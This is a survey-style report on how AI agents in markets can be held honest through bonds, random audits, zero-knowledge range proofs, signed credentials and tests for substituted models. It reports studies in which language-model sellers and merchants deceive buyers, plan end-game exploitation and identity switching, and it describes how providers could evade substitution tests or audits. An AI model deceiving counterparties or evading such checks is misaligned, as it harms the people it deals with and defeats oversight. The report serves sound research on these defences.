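An agent's reputation is worth nothing to it after its last job, so it has less reason to be honest on that job. On eBay, according to research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, negative feedback about sellers rises by 44% before they leave. If everyone knows which job is last, the problem can spread backwards. Customers expect cheating on the last job regardless, so the agent gains nothing by being honest on the second-to-last job, and so on back to the first. Keeping the end date uncertain helps, but a bond helps more, provided that the customer holds it until the time for complaints has passed, because losing it costs the agent as much on the last job as on the first.

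### Stakes among language-model agents

There is little evidence on how bonds affect language-model agents. Most of it comes from simulations with invented money. The measurements of deployed agent markets described above cover payments and ratings but don't test whether stakes make agents behave better. The infrastructure is further along. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026, under which a customer deposits the payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it.

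*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost the seller $4, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. A seller that passed off a poor product as good made $6, compared with $4 for selling a good one.

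In some markets, buyers had only ratings. In others, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 on a claim of good quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who cheats under a warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds 1/4. A challenge is worthwhile for a buyer who thinks there is more than a 1/8 chance that the seller cheated.

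| Average per market, over five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |

These results favour warrants, but the comparison put reputation at a disadvantage. Buyers had enough money to buy every product, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. In theory, every seller in the ratings-only markets should have cheated every time, but GPT-4o was far more honest. Buyers also learned the true quality for free after each purchase, and every justified challenge succeeded, so the experiment had no disputed failures.

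Lei and colleagues also asked sellers in the ratings-only markets about their plans. All of them planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% showed an intention to abandon a bad record and return under a new identity. In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and received messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With warrants, false sales fell to between 0 and 1 per market under the first two pressures, but only to 8 under the price war, compared with about 10 with ratings alone. The platform fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the messages. Markets with ratings alone had between 7 and 10 false sales in these runs, compared with 46 in the main experiment, so something other than the warrants, perhaps the conversation between sellers, reduced false sales at least as much as the warrants did.

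Lei and colleagues report that language-model sellers also cheated human buyers less with warrants than with ratings alone, in an experiment from *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025).

A penalty can also fail because the agent doesn't connect it with its own conduct. Under competitive pressure, Yang and colleagues' merchants had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% despite an instruction to be honest, and lowering their ratings and sales in response to complaints barely changed this. Their behaviour changed when software followed each fall in their rating with a short note, which didn't mention honesty but suggested that they reconsider whatever might have caused the fall. When the software also kept the lesson in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The four models date from 2025 or earlier,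 and newer ones may notice such losses unaided, but a designer should test this before relying on a bond.

Customers can also fail to respond to being cheated. In Erlei and Meub's expert markets, some customers could recognise each expert from round to round and remember how it had treated them. When experts were told to maximize their own payoff, four customers earned a combined $55 over 16 rounds with recognition and $160 without it. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. When experts were given no stated goal, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. In both cases, customers kept returning to experts who cheated them. A liability rule that obliged experts to solve the customer's problem worked better. In single-round markets with this rule, every customer took part and every problem was solved, although experts told to maximize their own payoff still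 overcharged.

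## Checking a claim with audits and zero-knowledge proofs

A bond or a rating deters lies only if someone detects them. Checking every claim may cost more than the claims are worth, but checking claims at random can also remove the incentive to lie if the penalty is large enough.

### Random audits

Suppose a lie earns an agent g if it goes undetected and costs the agent F if it is caught. If the other side catches lies with probability p, lying earns (1 − p)g − pF on average, compared with 0 for telling the truth. Lying is therefore unprofitable when p exceeds g/(g + F). If g is $10 and F is $90, the threshold is 10%, so the other side needs to check just over one claim in ten. With a penalty of only $10 the threshold rises to 50%, and with a penalty of $990 it falls to 1%. The threshold of 1/4 for warrants in Lei and colleagues' market comes from the same rule, with g at $2 and F at $6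 relative to honest selling.

The rule applies to the chance of catching a lie, which is usually lower than the chance of an audit. If audits catch only half of the lies in the claims they check, meeting the 10% threshold requires auditing 20% of claims. If an agent makes four claims at once and each audit checks one at random, an audit will miss a single lie three times out of four, so the audit rate has to be 40%.

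An auditor also needs a reason to keep auditing. Suppose a check costs the bakery $5 and catching a lie saves it $100. The bakery gains from checking only if it thinks more than 5% of claims are false. If every agent were honest, it would stop checking, and agents would again gain by lying. In equilibrium, 5% of claims are false and the bakery loses an average of $5 per claim, either to lies or to checks. If it could commit to auditing just over 10% of claims at random, nobody would lie, and it would spend about 50 cents per claim.

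*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested audits on language-model agents. GPT-4.1 played both a trader who proposed trades and a risk manager who approved or rejected them. Only the trader knew whether a trade was a hedge, which reduces an existing risk, or speculation. About half of the trades were ambiguous, meaning hedges that complied with the firm's limits by a margin of at most 8%.

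With each trade, the trader filled in four fields that software could check (intent, risk, exposure to price changes and confidence) and added an explanation of up to 60 words. The risk manager audited with a fixed probability, which Bańka and Chudziak varied from 0 to 1. A full audit compared all four fields with the true state. In a comparison condition, the trader sent only the trade. Each setting covered 1,000 trades.

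With the fields, the risk manager approved over 96% of ambiguous trades at every audit rate, and fewer than 1% of the trades it approved broke the limits. Without the fields, it approved about 9% of ambiguous trades when it never audited and none when it always did. The two agents' combined payoff per ambiguous trade was 1.64 with the fields and no audits, and 1.54 with the fields and constant audits, which themselves reduced the payoff. Without the fields, the payoffs were 0.24 and −0.07.

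Longer explanations can't account for this gap, because the trader's text averaged only 17 or 18 words. The approval rule compared the fields with the firm's limits and treated the text as background. However, it also required the risk manager to reject most ambiguous trades that came without fields, so the design produced much of the gap. Bańka and Chudziak didn't test explanations without fields, which would have separated the effect of the structure from that of the added information.

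The audits seem to have deterred very little lying. Under the standard payoffs, the trader gained 1 when a bad trade was approved and lost 2 when it failed an audit, so deterrence required a detection rate of about 1/3. In a more tempting version, the gain was 2 and the penalty was 1, which raised the threshold to about 2/3. The audit rate was 30% in both tests, too low to deter lying, yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. With the standard payoffs, fewer than 1% did even without audits. GPT-4.1 was probably filling in the fields honestly for some other reason, and a model trained to maximize its profit might not do so.

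Bańka and Chudziak also report that checking one random field was about as safe as checking all four. But none of the one-field audits failed, while 26% of full audits did. If the trader behaved the same way in both settings, one-field audits should have failed at least a quarter as often as full audits. The result is therefore weak evidence that spot checks deter lying.

### Proving that a hidden number is under a cap

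The audits in that experiment relied on a perfect record of the truth. A real auditor would have to inspect the other side's records, which that side may want to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof can replace the audit for some claims.

Suppose the bakery will buy the van only if it has done at most 100,000 kilometres. It has done 82,000, but the courier firm does not want to reveal the exact figure. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built and measured a gateway for requests like this. For the van, it would work as follows:

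1. The gateway sends the firm's agent a fresh random number, along with the rule to prove, its version, the names of both agents and the deal in question.
2. The firm's agent makes a cryptographic commitment to the mileage.
3. It computes a range proof, which shows that the committed number lies between 0 and the cap.
4. The gateway checks the proof, logs the result and tells the bakery's agent that the van passes.

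The commitment is C = vG + rH, where v is the mileage and r is a random number that the firm keeps secret. G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, where adding points is easy but working out how many times someone added a point to itself is infeasible. Because of r, every possible mileage is compatible with the same C, so C reveals nothing about the mileage. Without r, the bakery could find the mileage by trying every v until one gave C. The firm can't switch to another mileage later, because finding a second pair of numbers that gives the same C would require solving the infeasible problem.

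The gateway can also do arithmetic on these commitments. It subtracts C from 100,000G to get a commitment to the difference between the cap and the mileage, without learning that the difference is 18,000. The firm then proves that the mileage and the difference both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. If the van had done 140,000 kilometres, the difference would be −40,000, which in this arithmetic wraps around to a number far above the range.

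A prover can show that a number is in the range by committing separately to each of its 32 binary digits, proving that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which, and showing that together they make up the committed number. The digit proofs build on a scheme by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, which Gopalakrishna illustrates with small numbers. In the example, the prover wants to show that it knows a secret x, here 7, for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. It picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5. The prover computes 3 + 5 × 7 = 38 and sends 5, the remainder when 38 is divided by 11, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The verifier then checks that 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23, which is 9.

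A prover who could answer two different challenges after sending the same 8 could calculate x from the two answers. Someone who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one challenge and has to hope the verifier picks it. With 11 possible challenges, this guess is sometimes right, but real systems use numbers so large that it practically never is. The exchange also reveals nothing about x, because someone who doesn't know x could produce a matching exchange by choosing the challenge and answer first, then calculating the opening number.

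In the gateway, the prover computes the challenge itself by hashing the whole exchange so far, including the gateway's fresh random number. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if any part of the data changes. A proof the firm made for last week's deal therefore fails for today's.

Gopalakrishna's faster version uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses the range proof. On one processor core, a 608-byte proof for a 32-bit range took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check. A digit-by-digit version, written in a slower programming language, took 749 milliseconds to make a proof of 28 kilobytes. A cap needs two range proofs, so with Bulletproofs, making and checking both may take up to about 14 milliseconds.

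All eleven of Gopalakrishna's adversarial experiments produced the intended result. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed for another request, and rules without a valid signature from the team that sets policy. About 2,000 random attempts to forge a digit proof also failed, though Gopalakrishna notes that this tests only the software and that the security depends on the underlying mathematics.

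No language model takes part in the check. An attacker who hijacks the firm's agent with planted instructions can make it write that the van passes, but can't make it produce a valid proof of a false claim. The marketplace must also refuse deals that arrive without a proof, or the attacker can leave it out. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes similar proofs for limits on tasks that one agent delegates to another. The method works only for rules that software can state exactly, such as a cap or membership of a list, so it can't prove that a van is in good condition.

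### The source-integrity gap

The range proof shows that the number inside C is under the cap, but not that it came from the van's odometer. A firm whose van has done 140,000 kilometres can commit to 82,000 and produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the time it takes to make proofs.

The simplest fix is for whoever recorded the number to sign the commitment. The garage could read the odometer, commit to the figure and sign C. The firm could then prove facts about the number without being able to replace it. The bakery would have to trust the garage to read the odometer correctly, but it wouldn't have to trust the firm.

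Gopalakrishna also proposes a fix for when the prover runs on a machine that the other side doesn't trust. A program in an enclave reads the record and makes the commitment, and attestation shows which program did so. The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule and the gateway's random number, and the proof's challenge depends on a hash of the attestation. This prevents anyone from reusing the attestation with a different commitment, or the proof with a different attestation. The policy team signs the identity of the only program allowed to make these commitments.

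Gopalakrishna tested this repair only against a mock authority, which signs attestations with a key that anyone can derive. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched documents, but not that the system would withstand an attacker who controls the machine. Gopalakrishna has not yet run it on real enclaves and expects the attestation, at several kilobytes, to be much larger than the proof.

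Even on real hardware, the program could receive false data. An enclave on Amazon's cloud, for instance, has no network connection of its own and gets its data through a host computer, which could supply false records. Gopalakrishna addresses this with an encrypted connection from the database into the enclave, so that the host can delay the data but not change it. This cannot correct a false entry in the database, however. If somebody wound back the odometer before the garage read it, the bakery will be misled even if every later step works correctly.

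### What repeated answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only whether one statement is true, but the answers to several well-chosen questions can reveal a private number. Suppose the courier firm's agent can choose any amount and ask the bakery's agent to prove that the bakery's bank balance is at least that much. The firm knows only that the balance is below $8,192, and the true figure is $6,000.

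| Is the balance at least... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| $4,096 | Yes | $4,096 to $8,191 |
| $6,144 | No | $4,096 to $6,143 |
| $5,120 | Yes | $5,120 to $6,143 |
| $5,632 | Yes | $5,632 to $6,143 |
| $5,888 | Yes | $5,888 to $6,143 |
| $6,016 | No | $5,888 to $6,015 |

Seven more questions would reveal the balance to the dollar. The bakery's agent doesn't need to prove a "no", because failing to prove a "yes" reveals it. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so 32 answers are enough to find any 32-bit number. At 14 milliseconds each, that takes less than half a second.

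Limiting the number of questions helps, because k yes-or-no answers can split the possible values into at most 2ᵏ groups. After five answers, someone who started with the full 32-bit range would still face about 134 million possibilities. But the courier firm started with a much narrower range, and five answers brought it within $256 of the balance. A designer should therefore set the limit according to what the asker already knows. An asker can get around a per-agent limit by using several identities or pooling answers with other sellers.

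Restricting which questions an agent answers is more robust. If the bakery's agent only answers questions about multiples of $1,000, an asker can learn which $1,000 band the balance falls in but can't narrow it further, however many questions it asks. In Gopalakrishna's gateway, the policy team sets the caps, so an asker can't choose its own thresholds. The team could still let askers narrow down a number by issuing several rules with different caps for it.

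### Proving which model produced an output

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof for an agent that wants to judge a document before paying for it. The buyer scores encrypted documents for relevance without reading them and receives a hash of the highest-scoring one. The seller then sends that document encrypted with a new key, and proves in zero knowledge that the key decrypts it to a document with the same hash. The buyer locks its payment in a program that releases the money only if the seller reveals the key in time. The buyer therefore knows that the document it pays for is the one it scored, but a high relevance score does not show that the document is accurate.

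Proving that a particular model produced an output is a separate problem. The bakery might pay for an inspection report from a well-known model and receive one from a cheaper model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a routing service could secretly make this substitution to save money. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's identity has to cover billions of arithmetic steps instead of one comparison.

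The time needed to prove inference has fallen quickly. In August 2026, Gopalakrishna put inference proofs out of scope, citing about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on November 2. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100 graphics processor. That still took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

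*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month. It proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The table compares both systems with the range proof and with zkLLM, a 2024 system whose figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware differs between rows.

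| Proof | Time to make | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit range | 6.2 ms | 608 bytes | 1.0 ms |
| zkLLM, 7-billion-parameter model | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

A proof that takes seconds may be reasonable for a signed contract, but it would slow down every message in a negotiation. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a model's parameters, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already published.

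FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because the usual floating-point results can vary slightly with the software and the number of requests it handles together. The whole-number version can give different answers from the original model. Sable's version picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's version at every position. FlashProve's main benchmark also checked only one generated token per request. A customer should therefore ask which version of the model the proof covers and how much of the reply it covers.

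Checking only a sample of the computation can take much less work. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI*, the operator commits to the model's intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network, which the client checks in 12 milliseconds. Checking one path can miss cheating elsewhere, so this is another random audit, and how often the operator must be audited depends on g/(g + F). *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values that takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in the paper's tests, but the checker needs a copy of the model.

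*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is separate from Anthropic's project, samples the floating-point computation that the operator actually runs. If half of the computation is wrong, 20 random samples miss the problem only about once in a million times. But the operator derives the random choices by hashing its own data, so it could privately retry until the samples fell only on correct parts. To guard against about 2⁶⁴ retries, Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups. With the default settings, the system can still accept an operator that skips just under half of the computation. A version with fewer samples, 153 in all, took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so sampling doesn't yet guarantee fast proofs.

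### Signed tool receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, argues that inference proofs don't show what most users of AI agents need to know. A proof can be valid even if the model's statement is false, because it shows only that the model's computation was done correctly. Suppose the bakery's own agent reports that a search of the van's history found no accidents. The bakery wants to know whether the agent ran the search and what the search returned, and a proof that the right model wrote the report would show neither.

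In Basu's system, the model requests a search, but separate software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts and hashes of the input and output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model is never given, then compares the model's statements with the receipts. If the bakery's agent reports no accidents and the receipt lists two results, the software flags the contradiction.

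Basu tested this on 1,800 invented responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The system detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response. It found 94.2% of references to searches that never happened and 78.4% of made-up sources, which are harder to check because the software has to fetch the web page again. Real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones. The system also depends partly on the model labelling its own inferences accurately.

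Basu's argument about proving time has weakened, since it assumed that inference proofs take minutes per query. Basu's argument about the truth of tool outputs still holds, and Song also excludes this from what FlashProve-Next guarantees. However, Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This matters if the courier firm's agent shows its receipts to the bakery, because the firm controls the software and the signing key and can sign a receipt for a search that never took place.

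Basu and Song consider different threats. A receipt signed by the agent's own software lets a principal catch its agent's mistakes. A receipt can convince a stranger only if it is signed by someone the agent's principal doesn't control, such as the garage or the company that runs the vehicle-history database. Basu's receipts would need digital signatures for this, because checking one currently requires the same secret key that creates it, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one.

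### The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre, plans to combine signed data from the physical world with proofs that keep the details private. It announced its launch on November 9, 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) had set out plans to fund three research centres and smaller teams.

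CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent says that its firm meets the specification, has low carbon emissions and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential and the two firms have never dealt with each other. CCTI hypothesizes that agents able to verify such claims with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that humans, or AI agents without cryptography, would not. It plans to develop ways to tie data to its source, build proofs that combine such data without disclosing it, and study how agents negotiate with these tools.

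CCTI has not yet tested this hypothesis. A fair test would give the same pairs of agents the same confidential records and compare how often they reach good agreements with and without proofs. It would also need a group that makes the same claims in a structured form but can't prove them, because Bańka and Chudziak's risk manager approved nearly all ambiguous trades on unaudited claims. Some suppliers should have a reason to lie, or the test could not show what the proofs add. Even perfect proofs about production and finances would not reveal the lowest price a supplier would accept, so some worthwhile deals would probably still fail for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

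## Establishing which agent, model and principal is on the other side

A garage's signed mileage reading is useful to the bakery only if the bakery knows which key belongs to the garage. Agents have the same problem with each other. When an agent offers the courier firm $5,000 for the van on the bakery's behalf, the firm has four things to find out:

- which software it is dealing with
- whether the bakery authorised that software to act for it
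- whether the agent may make this particular purchase
- whether the model or code that the agent shows is the one that is running

Confirming whom an agent represents doesn't establish what it is allowed to do, and neither fact establishes which model it runs on. A bakery's genuine agent may have permission only to order flour, and an agent with permission to buy a van may have switched to a cheaper model last night.

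Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that a service gives a customer and that the customer's program sends with every request. The key shows only that the sender has the string, and anyone who copies it can use it. It identifies an account, but *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), points out that an agent using a person's account looks the same as that person. The service can't tell which agent is acting or what limits apply to it. Some keys do carry limits, but only the service that issued the key can check them. The courier firm couldn't check a key from the bakery's bank, and the bakery's agent couldn't safely show the firm such a key. A key also doesn't reveal which model wrote the request.

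### From the principal to a single request

A signed credential is a file of statements with a digital signature from whoever vouches for them. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes one for agents. It contains the agent's public key, its model, a hash of its tools, limits on what it may do, start and end dates, and a link to the credential above it. For the van, a chain of credentials could work like this:

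1. A company register signs a credential that links the bakery's name to the bakery's public key.
2. The bakery signs a credential for its agent's key. It lets the agent buy one used van for at most $6,000 before Friday, and appoint sub-agents that may not appoint others.
3. The agent signs a narrower credential for a sub-agent that may spend $100 on an inspection.
4. When the agent accepts a price of $5,000, it signs that exact request, along with the time and a fresh random number from the courier firm.

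The courier firm starts from the register's key, which it already trusts, and checks each signature in turn. It also checks the dates and limits, and it checks the random number so that nobody can replay an old request. It then hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the credential. An agent that has added a tool since the bakery approved it needs a new credential.

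In Zhou's chain, an agent can't give a sub-agent higher limits or a wider choice of models than it has itself. But limits on individual credentials don't cap total spending. If the bakery's agent gave three sub-agents $6,000 each, none would exceed the agent's own limit, but together they could spend $18,000. Somebody, such as the bakery's bank, has to count all spending against the original limit.

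An agent with permission to buy vans may still not be allowed to make a particular purchase, depending on the seller, the time or the bakery's latest policy. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) therefore propose a proof that ties one request to one agent, its circumstances and a specific version of the policy. They leave open how to show that the action the agent then takes is the one it proved was allowed.

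A credential may need to stop working because its key was stolen or the principal changed their mind. If credentials last an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use one. Revocation cancels a credential early, but only for counterparts that check its current status. A firm that downloads the list of revoked credentials once a day may accept a stolen one for up to a day after it is revoked. If the firm instead asks the issuer about every deal, the issuer learns who is trading with whom.

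The bakery's credential for its agent also contains its reservation price, which the agent shouldn't show to a seller. Selective disclosure lets an agent reveal only part of a credential. In a simple version, the issuer combines each field with its own random string, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent reveals its chosen fields and their random strings, and the courier firm checks them against the signed hashes. The firm can then see that the bakery authorised a van purchase without seeing the $6,000 limit, but it can't tell whether $5,000 is within that limit. Zhou's more private version uses BBS+ signatures, which also let an agent prove in zero knowledge that a hidden field meets a condition. Checking such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as checking an ordinary credential.

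### Five schemes from 2025 and 2026

No single scheme in use covers the whole chain of agent, model and principal. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents from different makers, starts with an agent card, a public file listing an agent's address, skills and login methods. The provider's name and a signature are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that someone who can alter a card could send calls to another host, remove a login requirement or add abilities that the agent lacks.

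A signature prevents this only if the client already knows which keys to accept. In the Agentic AI Foundation's description, the client fetches the key from an address supplied with the signature, so an impostor could sign a false card and point to its own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises operators to decide in advance which issuers to accept and what to do when one revokes a key.

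AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, deals with the authority to buy. Its credentials are called mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate, as PayPal describes it, shows card issuers and networks that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present. Each mandate can be open or closed. An open one sets limits in advance, such as "a used van for at most $6,000", and a closed one fixes the actual purchase. If the customer is away, the agent can sign the closed mandate with a key that the open one approves. (In April 2026, AP2's documentation still used an older set of intent, cart and payment mandates, so two implementations may not match.)

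Websites have usually recognised agents by network address and a label that the software supplies, both of which are easy to fake, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests. Visa explains that the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that merchants check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Eco, a vendor, says the protocol establishes which agent holds the key, and that AP2 doesn't.

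*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes two more public registries alongside the one for agents' reputations. The identity registry records who an agent is, and the validation registry records whether independent validators checked its work (Singh, 2026). Validators can repeat the work with a stake at risk, or rely on zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves. Monad's guide describes the identities as transferable. A cheat could therefore buy one with a good record, so a careful client would check when it was last transferred.

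The identity company Proof introduced x401 in June 2026. Under x401, the website first states what it requires. Proof's *x401* gives examples, including proof that a person is involved, proof of where they live, and proof that an organisation is in good standing. The agent then sends matching credentials, tied to a random number from the website. Zetrix's *Background* explains that x401 does not give an agent its own legal identity. The agent must show that a verified person or organisation authorised the action.

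| Scheme | What a valid check shows | Whom the checker has to trust | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card, if signed | The holder of a known key published this card | Whoever vouches for the key | Whether the agent has the listed skills |
| AP2 mandate | The customer, or a key the customer approved, agreed to the purchase | Whoever links the key to the customer | Which agent holds the key |
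| Visa's protocol | An agent that Visa has approved sent this request | Visa | Whether the customer wants this purchase |
| ERC-8004 entry | Who controls an identity and what others have recorded about it | The reviewers and validators | Whether the reviewers are independent |
| x401 response | Someone with the required credentials authorised the action | The credentials' issuer | Whether the agent is serving that person well |

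Most evidence of adoption comes from counts by companies that sell related products. Tyk's *A2A protocol* lists Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow among A2A's supporters. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* counts more than 60 launch partners for AP2 in September 2025, and Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* counts twelve for Visa's protocol a month later. RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports over 24,000 registered agents in the first week, but one party can register many. Proof's *Verified identity for every AI agent* advertises a network of more than 8,000 organisations that rely on its identity checks, but they don't necessarily all use x401 on their websites. None of these figures shows how many purchases agents have made under the schemes or how much fraud they have prevented.

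### Testing for a substituted model

A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not which model wrote it. Asking the model does not help, because it can be instructed to give a false answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) instructed three models from other companies to say they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models usually did.

Some resellers provide a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints (addresses where a program can query a model) from three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Endpoints that passed the test could still perform worse than the official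 model. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's thinking budget to save money.

Official-looking intermediaries can also substitute one model for another without telling the customer. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found such substitutions among ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several companies' models through one account.

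A seller that replaces only some of the replies is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks for random numbers and strings, because each model's attempts at randomness have their own patterns. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures each reply's surprisal, which is how unlikely the reply is under the tester's own copy of the advertised model. An honest operator's settings can raise or lower the surprisal of all replies, so the test first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

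The table compares these tests. The second row is an older test that checks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* tried it alongside fingerprinting on endpoints whose true model was known.

| Test | Share of replies replaced | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | All | 3% | 5% |
| Same distribution | All | 4.7% | 18.7% |
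| Random strings | 30% | 1.7% | 15% on average |
| Surprising replies, 200 requests | 10% | Up to 6.9% | 1% in the median case, 100% in the worst |

The random-string figures cover only pairs of models that differ enough for the test to work. The last test performed worst on the previous release of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform.

Even low error rates can produce many false accusations. If 100 of 2,000 endpoints cheat, an auditor using the fingerprint test would flag 95 of the cheats and 57 of the honest endpoints, so 37.5% of the alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to ban someone, though it does justify testing again or asking for stronger evidence.

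Identifying a model is harder through a finished agent than with direct access to the model. In Mei and colleagues' study, one endpoint openly added its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones. Nearly every agent has such instructions, as well as tools and a memory, so the courier firm could easily mistake an honest agent for one running a substitute model.

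A dishonest provider can also recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. Mei and colleagues' method uses requests that look ordinary, which are harder to single out than requests for random strings.

### Repeating the computation

If the checker has the model's weights, it can run the same input again and compare the outputs. Requiring an exact match doesn't work, because small rounding differences change the text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

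*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves much of this problem by sharing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest. With the same seed, the checker adds the same noise, and over 98% of tokens match. For each token that doesn't match, the checker measures how far its score, with the noise added, fell below the highest. Within 300 tokens, the method rated a sample from a model compressed to 4 bits as more suspicious than one from the original model over 99.9% of the time. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the two sides used different processors.

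When the provider of a hosted model doesn't share the seed, a checker can compare only the text, and some models produce much more consistent text than others. In Zhou's study of nine models, the character-level match between repeated runs ranged from 0.17 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.99 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Zhou also calculates that if n randomly chosen requests all pass the check, we can be 99% confident that the agent's outputs would fail on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of similar requests. This limit is about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. An agent that switches models only for its largest deals could easily stay below either limit.

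Repeating a negotiator's computation also requires showing the checker the whole input, which includes the principal's private instructions and perhaps its reservation price. The courier firm therefore shouldn't repeat the bakery's computation itself, but a neutral auditor could.

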